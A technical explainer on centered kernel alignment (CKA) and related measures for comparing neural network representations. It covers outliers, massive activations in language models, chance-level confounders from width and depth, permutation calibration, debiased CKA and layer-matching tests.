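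Davari and colleagues count this as a failure, since the move preserves the local geometry of each cube. But the two cubes barely form separate groups before the move. In 1,000 dimensions, two points in the same cube are typically 12.91 apart, and two points in different cubes 12.96. Many of a point's nearest neighbours therefore lie in the other cube, so a measure based on neighbours would also detect the move. The move turns what is nearly one cloud into two distant clouds, so a low score is reasonable.

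RBF CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. At one-fifth of the median the move had no effect, but this doesn't indicate robustness because, as with the square, so narrow a bandwidth brings the score close to 1 for almost any two representations. Davari and colleagues also regard this bandwidth as much less informative than wider ones.

RBF CKA protects against a single outlier. Its kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so one distant input can change only its own row and column, and each entry by at most 1. This hardly matters among 10,000 inputs. In the linear kernel, the outlier's entries grow without bound as it moves farther away.

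The second experiment used a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Davari and colleagues took the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and fitted a linear classifier, which labelled about 91 per cent of them correctly. They then shifted the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that does not cross the classifier's boundaries. A linear classifier depends on an activation vector *x* only through its inner products with the weight vectors *w*. If *v* is at right angles to every *w*, then ⟨*w*, *x* + *cv*⟩ = ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ for any *c*, so neither the labels nor the margins change.

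As the class moved away, CKA fell towards 0, while the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly in both versions. The move changed the geometry without changing anything the classifier uses. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, though only at relatively large distances. This experiment is the more convincing of the two because it ties the comparison to something a network does with its activations.

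Noise can lower the score in a similar way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation with strong, task-irrelevant random noise added. When the noise is spread over many units, each input ends up similar only to itself, and CKA with the clean version falls to the order of √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of dimensions the clean representation occupies and *n* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

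### Differences in small directions

The opposite error is a high score for representations that differ in an important way. Suppose we stretch the first axis of the square by 3 and then delete the second unit. A and B now share the vector (3, 0), and C and D share (−3, 0). No later layer can separate A from B, but CKA between the stretched square and the version without the second unit is 0.994.

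When one deletes principal components from a representation and compares the result with the original, the scores depend only on the eigenvalues:

CKA = √(Σλ² over the components kept / Σλ² over all components)

Procrustes similarity = √(Σλ over the components kept / Σλ over all components)

The stretched square has eigenvalues 36 and 4. The deleted direction holds 10 per cent of the variance, so Procrustes similarity falls to 0.949. It accounts for only 1.2 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues, so CKA barely changes.

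Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same contrast, with CKA depending on the square of a component's variance and a close relative of Procrustes distance depending on the variance itself. To show the consequences, they gradually adjusted random noise to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, and measured how well a classifier could read the experiment's variables from the noise as it changed. On one dataset, where the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, the noise reached a CKA close to 1 while the classifier still could not tell the two conditions apart as well as it could from the real recordings.

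Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already measured the problem in a language model. They deleted the principal components of BERT base's 768-unit last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and at each stage trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. Their threshold for detecting the damage was the average dissimilarity between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

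The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows how much change each measure failed to detect. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a version of CCA that gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the representation.

| Measure | Components deleted before the measure noticed | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
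| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Only about 23 of the 768 components were left when CKA registered a change larger than the one between two training runs.

PWCCA can detect changes early because it responds to low-variance directions, but this also makes it sensitive to the noise in them. Unlike CKA, it incorrectly gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

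Ding and colleagues then repeated the deletion test with ten BERT models, fourteen degrees of deletion and five layers, and correlated each measure's dissimilarity scores with the losses in probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. When the representations differed in depth and random seed instead, CKA correlated slightly better than the others on the same reviews, at 0.91 compared with 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for PWCCA. CKA's weakness is therefore specific to changes in low-variance directions.

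How often such directions matter depends on how training distributes variance among the features a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment in which small networks learned to output two features of varying difficulty. Under RSA with Euclidean distances, which depends on variance as CKA does, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. *Representation biases* (2025) explains the pattern: easy features can take up much more variance than hard ones with a similar role in the computation, so methods that treat variance as importance will mostly reflect the easy ones.

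### Very large activations in language models

In large language models, a few units often have values far above the rest. Researchers call these outliers massive activations, rogue dimensions or outlier dimensions, depending on where they occur. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outliers in layer outputs appear in the early layers, persist through the middle layers and fade in the last ones. They occur in the same few units, and mostly on the first token of a text or on tokens that carry little meaning, such as a full stop.

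Outlier activations differ greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds.

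The effect on CKA depends on what the rows of the representation are. If each row is a token, the first tokens form a small group far from everything else. When both models separate that group, both Gram matrices approach the same matrix, *uu*ᵀ in the derivation above, and CKA approaches 1 however the models represent the remaining tokens. Davari and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the group is far away in only one of the two representations. If each row is a whole text, the huge value may be nearly the same in every row, in which case centring removes it.

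Plain cosine similarity involves no centring and has no such protection. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean-pooled vectors of word pairs in text-generating models and at first found a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly every pair, including random ones. A single early token dominated each average, so the study then left out the first token. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) had the same problem when it compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, dimensions with very large values substantially inflated the similarity between languages, so the study set them to zero before computing it.

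The clearest example for CKA comes from a study of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B before distillation, using sampled tokens from 200 texts as rows. The middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.99, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Almost any middle layer of one model matched almost any middle layer of the other, with an average CKA of 0.98.

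In both models the largest unit had an average absolute activation about 50 times that of the median unit. Yang and colleagues removed the top 1 per cent of units, 20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one, and recomputed the scores. The best-matching layers were then closer to the same relative depth in the two models, and the last layers scored only 0.38. This change after removing so few units is stronger evidence that 0.99 was too high than the gap in mathematics scores, since similar representations can support different abilities.

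Some models are less lopsided. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single dimension held about 9 per cent of the variance on average, with a range from 1 to 17 per cent, and the top five together held about 19 per cent. The study calls this concentration moderate, which is fair for measures based on variance, but CKA squares the eigenvalues. If one dimension held 9 per cent of the variance and the other 91 per cent were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, that one dimension would account for about 91 per cent of Σλ². Two models that agreed on it and on nothing else would have a CKA of about 0.91. Real layers spread the rest of their variance less evenly, which makes the figure smaller, but a dimension with a moderate share of the variance can still determine most of the score.

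Researchers have tried several corrections. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2's activations for clean and corrupted text. Citing Davari and colleagues, they removed the five highest-variance units before computing CKA. Yang and colleagues selected units by average absolute size instead. Variance is the better criterion for CKA, because centring already removes a unit that is large but constant. Another method is to standardise every unit to the same variance, which *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces to 2021 work on cosine similarity. This stops large units from dominating, but it also gives units that are mostly noise the same weight as the others.

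All of these corrections depend on a cutoff, such as five units or 1 per cent, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. A CKA that is high both with and without the largest units is much better evidence of similarity than either value alone.

### When the largest directions matter to the network

Davari and colleagues did not intend their results as a case against CKA. They write that in many applications networks need not undergo some of the problematic changes, and they introduced the shifts in their own tests by hand. They advise using several measures, relating each result to the kind of similarity the measure captures, and taking particular care with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones. But such shifts also arise without anyone designing them. When the researchers trained a network to produce a layer similarity map they had chosen, the network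 moved part of one class away from the rest. They also cite evidence that a few dominant images cause the large blocks of high similarity in the maps of very wide or deep networks.

Whether a shift makes CKA misleading depends on whether the later layers use the direction of the shift. If all the weights applied to a layer's output are orthogonal to that direction, the next layer's output does not change, as with the classifier on CIFAR-10. CKA then gives a low score because of a difference that has no effect on the network's output.

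This is harder to achieve in transformers, because each block first divides its input by a scale computed over all units. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that a very large dimension dominates this scale, so a small relative error in that dimension disturbs every other one. For example, dividing the vector (100, 1, 1) by its root mean square, 57.7, gives (1.73, 0.0173, 0.0173). If the first value rises to 110, the other two become 0.0157 after division, a drop of 9 per cent, even though their original values did not change. A later layer that gives the first unit zero weight therefore still receives different inputs.

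There is also direct evidence that networks use their large dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer units that take extreme values for most inputs generally help the model predict frequent words. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations are only a side effect of making one set of units serve too many functions. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models still developed the same outlier on the first token inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier stronger.

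Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model partly to match a large model's hidden activations. They expected that ignoring the massive dimensions in this comparison might help, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 11.3 to 5.6 per cent when the small model learned from hidden activations alone, and from 55.6 to 45.3 per cent when it also learned from the large model's next-token predictions. The units that had inflated CKA therefore carried something the training needed. A similarity score without them measures how alike the two models are in everything else, and a researcher who removes them cannot assume they were an error.

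CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions can also be appropriate. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) computed CKA between each layer of a language model and its neighbours, using the last token of each text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these CKA values closely followed changes in the top three principal components on four of five datasets, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. On the fifth, Alpaca, the correlation was 0.41.

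They then fine-tuned the chat model and put the old weights back a few layers at a time. The loss rose most where CKA between neighbouring layers had been lowest before fine-tuning, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.88. In the base version of the model, which had no chat training, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15. The largest directions therefore helped predict which layers fine-tuning would change most in the chat model, but were of little use for this in the base model.

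## Similarity that arises by chance

Linear CKA between two unrelated representations is above zero, and often far above it. For example, there are 24 ways to pair the four corners of the square with those of its copy stretched by 3. Eight of these pairings, including the correct one, give a CKA of 0.78, eight give 0.70 and eight give 0.08, so a random pairing scores 0.52 on average. A score of 0.78 on four inputs is therefore very weak evidence of similarity.

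The chance level usually falls as the number of inputs grows, but it also depends on layer width and the number of layer pairs searched. Gröger and colleagues call the last two effects the width confounder and the depth confounder.

### The width confounder

Let *X* and *Y* be two tables with *n* rows and *d* columns, filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖), and its typical value follows from counting entries:

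1. *Y*ᵀ*X* has *d*² entries. Each is a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers, which averages zero, but its square averages *n*. The numerator is therefore about *nd*².
2. *X*ᵀ*X* has *d* diagonal entries, each a sum of *n* squares and so close to *n*. Their squares add up to *dn*². The other entries, roughly *d*² of them, have squares that average *n*. Together this makes *dn*² + *nd*² = *nd*(*n* + *d*), and the same holds for *Y*ᵀ*Y*.
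3. The product of the two norms is therefore *nd*(*n* + *d*), and CKA is about *d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 1,024 inputs, the linear CKA between two unrelated layers is 0.11 if each has 128 units, 0.5 if each has 1,024, and 0.89 if each has 8,192. In a very wide random layer, any two inputs have activation vectors nearly at right angles, so each input is similar only to itself, and the Gram matrices of any two such layers are nearly the same. RBF CKA with a tiny bandwidth has the same problem.

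If the layers have different widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, the chance level is √(*d*₁*d*₂ / ((*n* + *d*₁)(*n* + *d*₂))). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. The formula gives a score of 0.07 for the narrowest and 0.71 for the widest. The score approaches 1 only if both layers widen.

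Width also inflates the scores of layers that really are similar. Suppose each unit of one layer has a correlation ρ with its counterpart in the other and with no other unit. With unlimited inputs CKA would be ρ², but Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured score goes to 1 as the layers widen. By the same counting as before, the measured score at a given width is about *b* + (1 − *b*)ρ², where *b* is the chance level *d* / (*n* + *d*). For ρ = 0.5 the true CKA is 0.25, but with 1,024 inputs the measured score would be 0.33 at 128 units, 0.63 at 1,024 and 0.92 at 8,192.

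### Why real layers have a lower chance level

The units of a trained network are correlated and have unequal variances. Let *T* be the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of *X*, and *S* the sum of their squares, so that the participation ratio PR is *T*² / *S*. The numerator of CKA is now about *n* × *T* × the same sum for *Y*. The squared norm ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² is about *n*²*S* + *nT*², which equals *T*² × *n*(*n* + PR) / PR. The sums *T* cancel, and for two layers with the same participation ratio the chance level is

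PR / (*n* + PR)

The formula is the earlier one with the participation ratio in place of the width. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units, each with a participation ratio of 50, score 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. If the variance were spread evenly over all the units, they would score 0.80.

In language models the participation ratio is often far below the width. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, a layer's largest dimension holds 9 per cent of the variance on average. A layer with that share has a participation ratio of at most 1 / 0.09², or 123, whatever its width, so the chance level with 1,024 inputs is at most 0.11. If two principal components hold half the variance, the ratio is at most 8 and the chance level is under 0.01. However, the score then depends on very few directions, which leads to the problems described in the previous section.

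These formulas use the participation ratio that unlimited inputs would give. If the ratios are instead measured on the *n* inputs of a study, the average linear CKA over all possible pairings is exactly √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (*n* − 1), whatever the distribution of the data. In the square example the ratios are 2 and 1.22, which gives 1.56 / 3 = 0.52, as before. Researchers can therefore calculate the average chance level of any reported CKA from the eigenvalues of the two layers.

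Noise spread over many units raises the participation ratio, and with it the chance level. When only one representation is very noisy, the chance level is the √(*k*/*n*) from the previous section's noise example. When both are noisy, chance alone can keep the score high. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, raw CKA stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 even after noise had overwhelmed the signal that the two representations shared.

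Murphy and colleagues showed the effect on real recordings by comparing two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than after they shuffled the pictures. Random matrices of the same size scored differently from the shuffled scans, even when the mean and spread of each measuring point matched. The researchers suggest that CKA responds to a general pattern in brain responses. The participation ratio offers a simpler explanation. Matching each measuring point's mean and spread does not reproduce the correlations between points, and those correlations lower the chance level.

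Other measures have different chance levels. For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, two unrelated representations of *n* inputs give each input two random sets of *k* neighbours, which share a fraction *k* / (*n* − 1) of their members on average. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is about 0.01 at any width. RSA stays near zero because it is a correlation, while projection-weighted CCA approaches its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs.

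### The depth confounder

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compute CKA for every pair and report the highest value. Two networks of 32 and 40 layers have 1,280 pairs. The highest of many chance scores tends to exceed the average one, and Gröger and colleagues bound the excess as follows:

1. Let the chance scores have mean μ and a spread σ, such that the probability of a score at least *t* above μ is no more than exp(−*t*² / 2σ²).
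2. The probability that at least one of *M* scores is that high is no more than *M* times as large. This holds even if the scores are related, as those of neighbouring layers are.
3. The bound in step 2 drops below 1 once *t* exceeds σ√(2 log *M*). The expected maximum therefore cannot lie much further above μ than that.

The excess grows at most with the square root of log *M*. Increasing the number of pairs *M* from 4 to 16,384 raises the upper bound, σ√(2 log *M*), from 1.7σ to 4.4σ.

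For linear CKA between unrelated normal data, the standard deviation of chance scores, σ, is about √2 / (*n* + PR), where *n* is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio. With 1,000 inputs and a low participation ratio, σ is 0.0014, so even the highest score among 16,384 independent pairs would be only about 0.006 above the average chance score. With 100 inputs, it would be about 0.06 above. The gap can be larger when one or two directions dominate, because very high chance scores are then more common than the calculation in step 1 implies for this σ.

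Differences in chance level between layer pairs matter more. If the chance levels in a grid range from 0.05 to 0.4, the highest score will be about 0.4 even if no two layers are related. Searching for the highest score then finds the pair with the highest participation ratios. Deeper models have more pairs to search, and they are often wider too.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both confounders with a permutation test, which measures the chance level on the study's own data:

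1. Compute the summary that the study will report, such as the CKA of one pair of layers or the highest CKA in the whole grid.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's representations, so that each input of the first network is paired with a random input of the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the second network, which keeps the relations among its layers intact.
3. Recompute the same summary, including any search for the best pair. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times.
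4. Sort the original score together with the 200 shuffled ones. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the critical value τ is the 191st smallest of the 201.
5. Rescale the original score *s* to (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is below τ.

If the two networks are unrelated, the original score is equally likely to take any place among the 201 scores. The probability that it exceeds the 191st lowest is then at most 10 in 201, whatever the distribution of the scores. The test also gives a *p*-value, the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the original. With 200 shuffles, the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

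The rescaling in step 5 undoes the inflation in the example of correlated units. The measured score was *b* + (1 − *b*)ρ², and subtracting *b* and dividing by 1 − *b* gives ρ². At 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, 0.63 becomes 0.25. Step 5 uses the critical value, which is slightly above the average chance level *b*, so calibrated scores are slightly too low.

Shuffling takes little computation for CKA, because the Gram matrices need computing only once and each shuffle reorders one of them. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. The critical value stabilized after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

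The calibration method was tested on synthetic representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions. For unrelated representations, raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The test wrongly reported similarity in at most 5 per cent of cases, as designed. When the two representations shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Very weak signals received a calibrated score of zero, so a zero shows only that the test found no similarity above chance.

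A test of the depth confounder used pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many units as inputs. The raw maximum CKA was higher for 128 layers than for 2, while the calibrated maximum stayed level. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem, because some pairs pass the test by chance. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 819 of the 16,384 pairs in a 128-by-128 grid do so, and the maximum is the highest score among them.

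In real vision networks with the same training but different widths, the critical value rose with the combined width of the two layers being compared (correlation 0.88, with 1,024 images throughout). The correction therefore adapts to layer width.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the two networks are unrelated, any pairing of their rows is as likely as any other. Grouped inputs violate this assumption. If the rows are tokens, those from one text resemble one another in both networks, and a free shuffle breaks up these groups. The shuffled scores then vary too little, and the critical value is too low. Gröger and colleagues advise using shuffles that keep the groups together, such as swapping whole texts of equal length.

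There is also no true scale of similarity to check a calibrated score against. A score of 0.4 does not mean twice as much similarity as 0.2 in any sense that applies across measures. A low *p*-value also doesn't mean much on its own. In one study, all 204 pairs of vision and language models passed the significance test at the 5 per cent level, although CKA showed no clear rise with model size after calibration.

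Shuffling also leaves other distortions in place. For example, outlying first tokens can produce near-perfect CKA. Shuffling the rows lowers this score, so calibration does not detect the distortion. For the same reason, calibration does not remove similarity already present in the raw inputs. Gröger and colleagues mention a 2022 method that estimates this similarity by regression and removes it.

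### Debiased CKA

Another option is to remove the chance level inside the formula. For two unrelated Gram matrices, the products of corresponding off-diagonal entries average roughly zero. The diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, are always positive. In the example of random normal data they are all about *d*, so their products add up to about *nd*², the whole numerator found above.

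Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. It replaces HSIC in all three places of the CKA formula with an estimator that statisticians published in 2007:

HSICᵤ = [⟨*K̃*, *L̃*⟩ + *s*(*K̃*)*s*(*L̃*) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2⟨*r*(*K̃*), *r*(*L̃*)⟩ / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

Here *K̃* and *L̃* are the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, *s* is the sum of all entries and *r* is the list of row sums. The last two terms do the centring without using any input's similarity to itself. In the square example, the three possible scores change from 0.78, 0.70 and 0.08 to 0.59, 0.41 and −0.99, which average zero. As the last score shows, debiased CKA can be negative.

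In Murphy and colleagues' test with random matrices, debiased CKA stayed at zero at every width. On the brain scans, it was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for the correct pairing. It also recovered a known pattern that ordinary CKA had obscured, in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. Kornblith and colleagues had added the correction to an updated version of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers kept publishing results with ordinary CKA. A reported CKA value is hard to interpret if the study does not state which version it used.

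Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA closely agreed on 1,024 inputs. Unlike calibration, debiasing needs no shuffles and has no cutoff that sets weak similarity to zero. Calibration works for any measure with a known maximum, including those for which nobody has derived a debiased version. It also corrects for the search over layers. With debiasing alone, the highest of many scores still tends to be above zero for unrelated networks.

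### When the units are also a sample

Debiased CKA can err in the other direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, consider recordings from only some of a system's units, as in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a tiny share of the neurons in a brain area. The numerator of CKA compares units of one system with units of the other, and debiasing makes it correct on average. The denominator compares each system with itself, and so includes each unit paired with itself, which makes it too large. If each system has participation ratio PR and the study records *Q* units from each, debiased CKA comes out at about

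true CKA / (1 + (PR − 1) / *Q*)

Two perfectly matched populations with a participation ratio of 300 score 0.40 when only 200 units are recorded. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* also found that both CKA and CCA underestimate similarity when too few neurons are recorded.

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed at zero in their random-matrix test, and concluded that it does not depend on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true similarity is zero, because the error multiplies the true similarity and zero times any factor is still zero. Their own estimator also skips pairs in which a unit is matched with itself. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes from the same brain area of one monkey, where the correct similarity is 1. Their estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary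 and debiased CKA were far too low.

The right score depends on whether the recorded units are everything being compared or a sample from a larger population. Chun and colleagues also tested their estimator on two layers with random weights that receive the same random inputs. They set the true CKA at 1, because with infinitely many units both layers would have the same Gram matrix. Gröger and colleagues also passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, but they treated any similarity as an artefact. Both choices make sense for their purposes. A study that records every unit of two artificial layers usually wants to compare those particular layers, so debiased CKA suits it. A study that keeps a random subset of the units, perhaps to save memory, has the same problem as the neuroscientists.

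### A distance without bias

None of these corrections makes the CKA estimate exactly right on average. HSIC is an average of products, so it can be estimated from a sample without bias. CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator.

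They study a related quantity that does have one, the centered kernel distance (CKD):

CKD² = HSIC(*K*, *K*) + HSIC(*L*, *L*) − 2 HSIC(*K*, *L*)

This is the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, averaged over pairs of inputs, after each matrix is divided by its number of units. It only adds and subtracts HSIC terms, so unbiased estimates of those terms give an unbiased estimate of it. For *M* inputs and *N*₁ and *N*₂ units, let ε = 1/*M* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂. Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²). This rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so photographs need not require more samples than simple patterns. In contrast, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues found in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that shape distances are hard to estimate from limited samples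 when the representations have many dimensions.

Unlike CKA, however, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations. It also has no upper limit, which makes its values difficult to compare between pairs of models. Xiong and colleagues do not recommend it over other measures.

They also criticise calibration by shuffling because it does not account for biased sampling of inputs or units. This is correct when the recorded units are only a sample. Shuffling gives the score of unrelated systems, but the rescaling also relies on identical systems scoring 1, and they score less when few units are recorded. The criticism matters much less when all of a layer's units are included, because the remaining bias of CKA is small with a thousand or more inputs.

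### Noise in the measurements and in the training data

Brain recordings differ from one trial to the next, and so do the activations of a network that randomly switches off units. Xiong and colleagues show that if this noise is independent across units, their estimator stays unbiased with a single presentation of each input. If the noise is correlated across units, the estimator requires two presentations, so that no response is multiplied by another from the same trial. This problem does not arise for most artificial networks, which give the same activations every time they process the same input.

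Noise in the training data is a separate matter because it changes the networks themselves. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate datasets with the same underlying rule. They measured whether close neighbours in one network's hidden layer were also close in the other's. Cleaner data always made the networks more alike, but more data did not always do so. Similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training examples exactly.

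A formula for two-layer linear networks gives the correlation between the two hidden representations. When the signal has five times the variance of the noise, the correlation is 0.83 with twice as many training examples as input dimensions. It falls to 0.33 with 1.1 times as many and to zero when the numbers are equal, then rises to 0.36 with half as many. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels showed the same dip. More test inputs make a similarity score more accurate, but they cannot raise a similarity that is low for this reason.

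### How many inputs and units a study needs

The participation ratio largely determines the answer. The table assumes two layers with the same ratio. The last column gives the debiased CKA of two perfectly matching populations with 1,000 units recorded from each.

| Participation ratio | Chance level of CKA with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a chance level of 0.05 | Debiased CKA of matching populations, 1,000 units each |
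|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 190 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 950 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1,900 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 9,500 | 0.67 |

Both kinds of bias stay below about 5 per cent if the number of inputs is at least 19 times the participation ratio, and so is the number of units when the units are a sample. A ratio measured on few inputs is too low, since it cannot exceed *n* − 1 for *n* inputs, so researchers should check that it stops rising as they add inputs. Debiased CKA does not need as many inputs to lower the chance level, but it still has random error. For partly similar layers, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

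When the units, like the inputs, are only a sample, Xiong and colleagues advise using about equal numbers of each. With 100 of each, ε is 0.03. Raising only the number of inputs to 1,000 lowers ε to 0.021, while raising both to 1,000 lowers it to 0.003. In their comparison of four trained networks and six brain recordings, balanced samples ranked the similarities between systems about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many inputs or ten times as many units, but not both.

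## Comparing the layers of a network

Many studies that use CKA compute it for every pair of layers and show the results as a coloured grid, called a layer similarity map. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the CKA between layers *i* and *j*. When both axes show the same network, the diagonal is 1 because each layer is compared with itself, and the grid is symmetric about the diagonal. When the axes show two different networks, neither has to be true, and high values along the diagonal mean that layers at the same position correspond.

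Maps comparing every pair of layers can be very large. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) recorded activations before and after each normalisation step, nonlinearity and residual connection, so a network of 164 layers gives more than 500 rows and about 125,000 distinct pairs. Storing these activations for a whole test set takes too much memory, so they processed 256 images at a time. For each pair, they computed the three HSIC terms of debiased CKA on each batch, averaged each term over the batches, then computed the CKA ratio from the averages. The result converges to the same value regardless of batch size.

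In a map of layer similarity, a bright band along the diagonal that fades on both sides indicates gradual change. A bright square is a run of layers with nearly the same Gram matrix, and a checkerboard means that two kinds of layer alternate. Kornblith and colleagues checked their reading of one map using linear classifiers. They deepened a convolutional network by repeating its layers, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9 per cent with 10 layers to 94.8 with 18, then fell to 91.3 with 66. In the map of the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

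### The layer-matching test

The main evidence in CKA's favour is a test with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. If the copies learn the same things in the same order, the best match should be the layer at the same position. They repeated the test on the 12-sublayer encoders of ten transformer translation models. The table shows how often each measure identified the right layer.

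| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9% |
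| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |

The convolutional networks have nine layers apart from the output, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. CCA and SVCCA did about as well as guessing, or worse, and changing SVCCA's variance threshold did not help.

Layer width probably explains part of this failure, because wide layers score much higher by chance, which favors them in the search for the best match. For two unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation is about *p*₂ / *n*, where *p*₂ is the width of the wider layer and *n* is the number of inputs. The first layers here have 16,384 units (32 × 32 image positions times 16 channels), so with 50,000 training images they score about 0.33 by chance against any narrower layer. The last hidden layer has only 64 units, and its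 chance score against its true counterpart is about 0.001.

In the transformers, every layer has the same width, so no layer has such an advantage. The test also used 75,804 tokens as rows. Every measure did much better than guessing, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points where the researchers recorded activations in each sublayer. CKA's large lead in 2019 was therefore specific to networks whose layers differ greatly in width.

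The test also checks only the order of the scores. A measure that gave 0.31 to the right layer and 0.30 to all the others would pass perfectly. Passing shows that CKA can find corresponding layers, but not that a CKA of 0.9 means strong similarity or that 0.4 means weak similarity.

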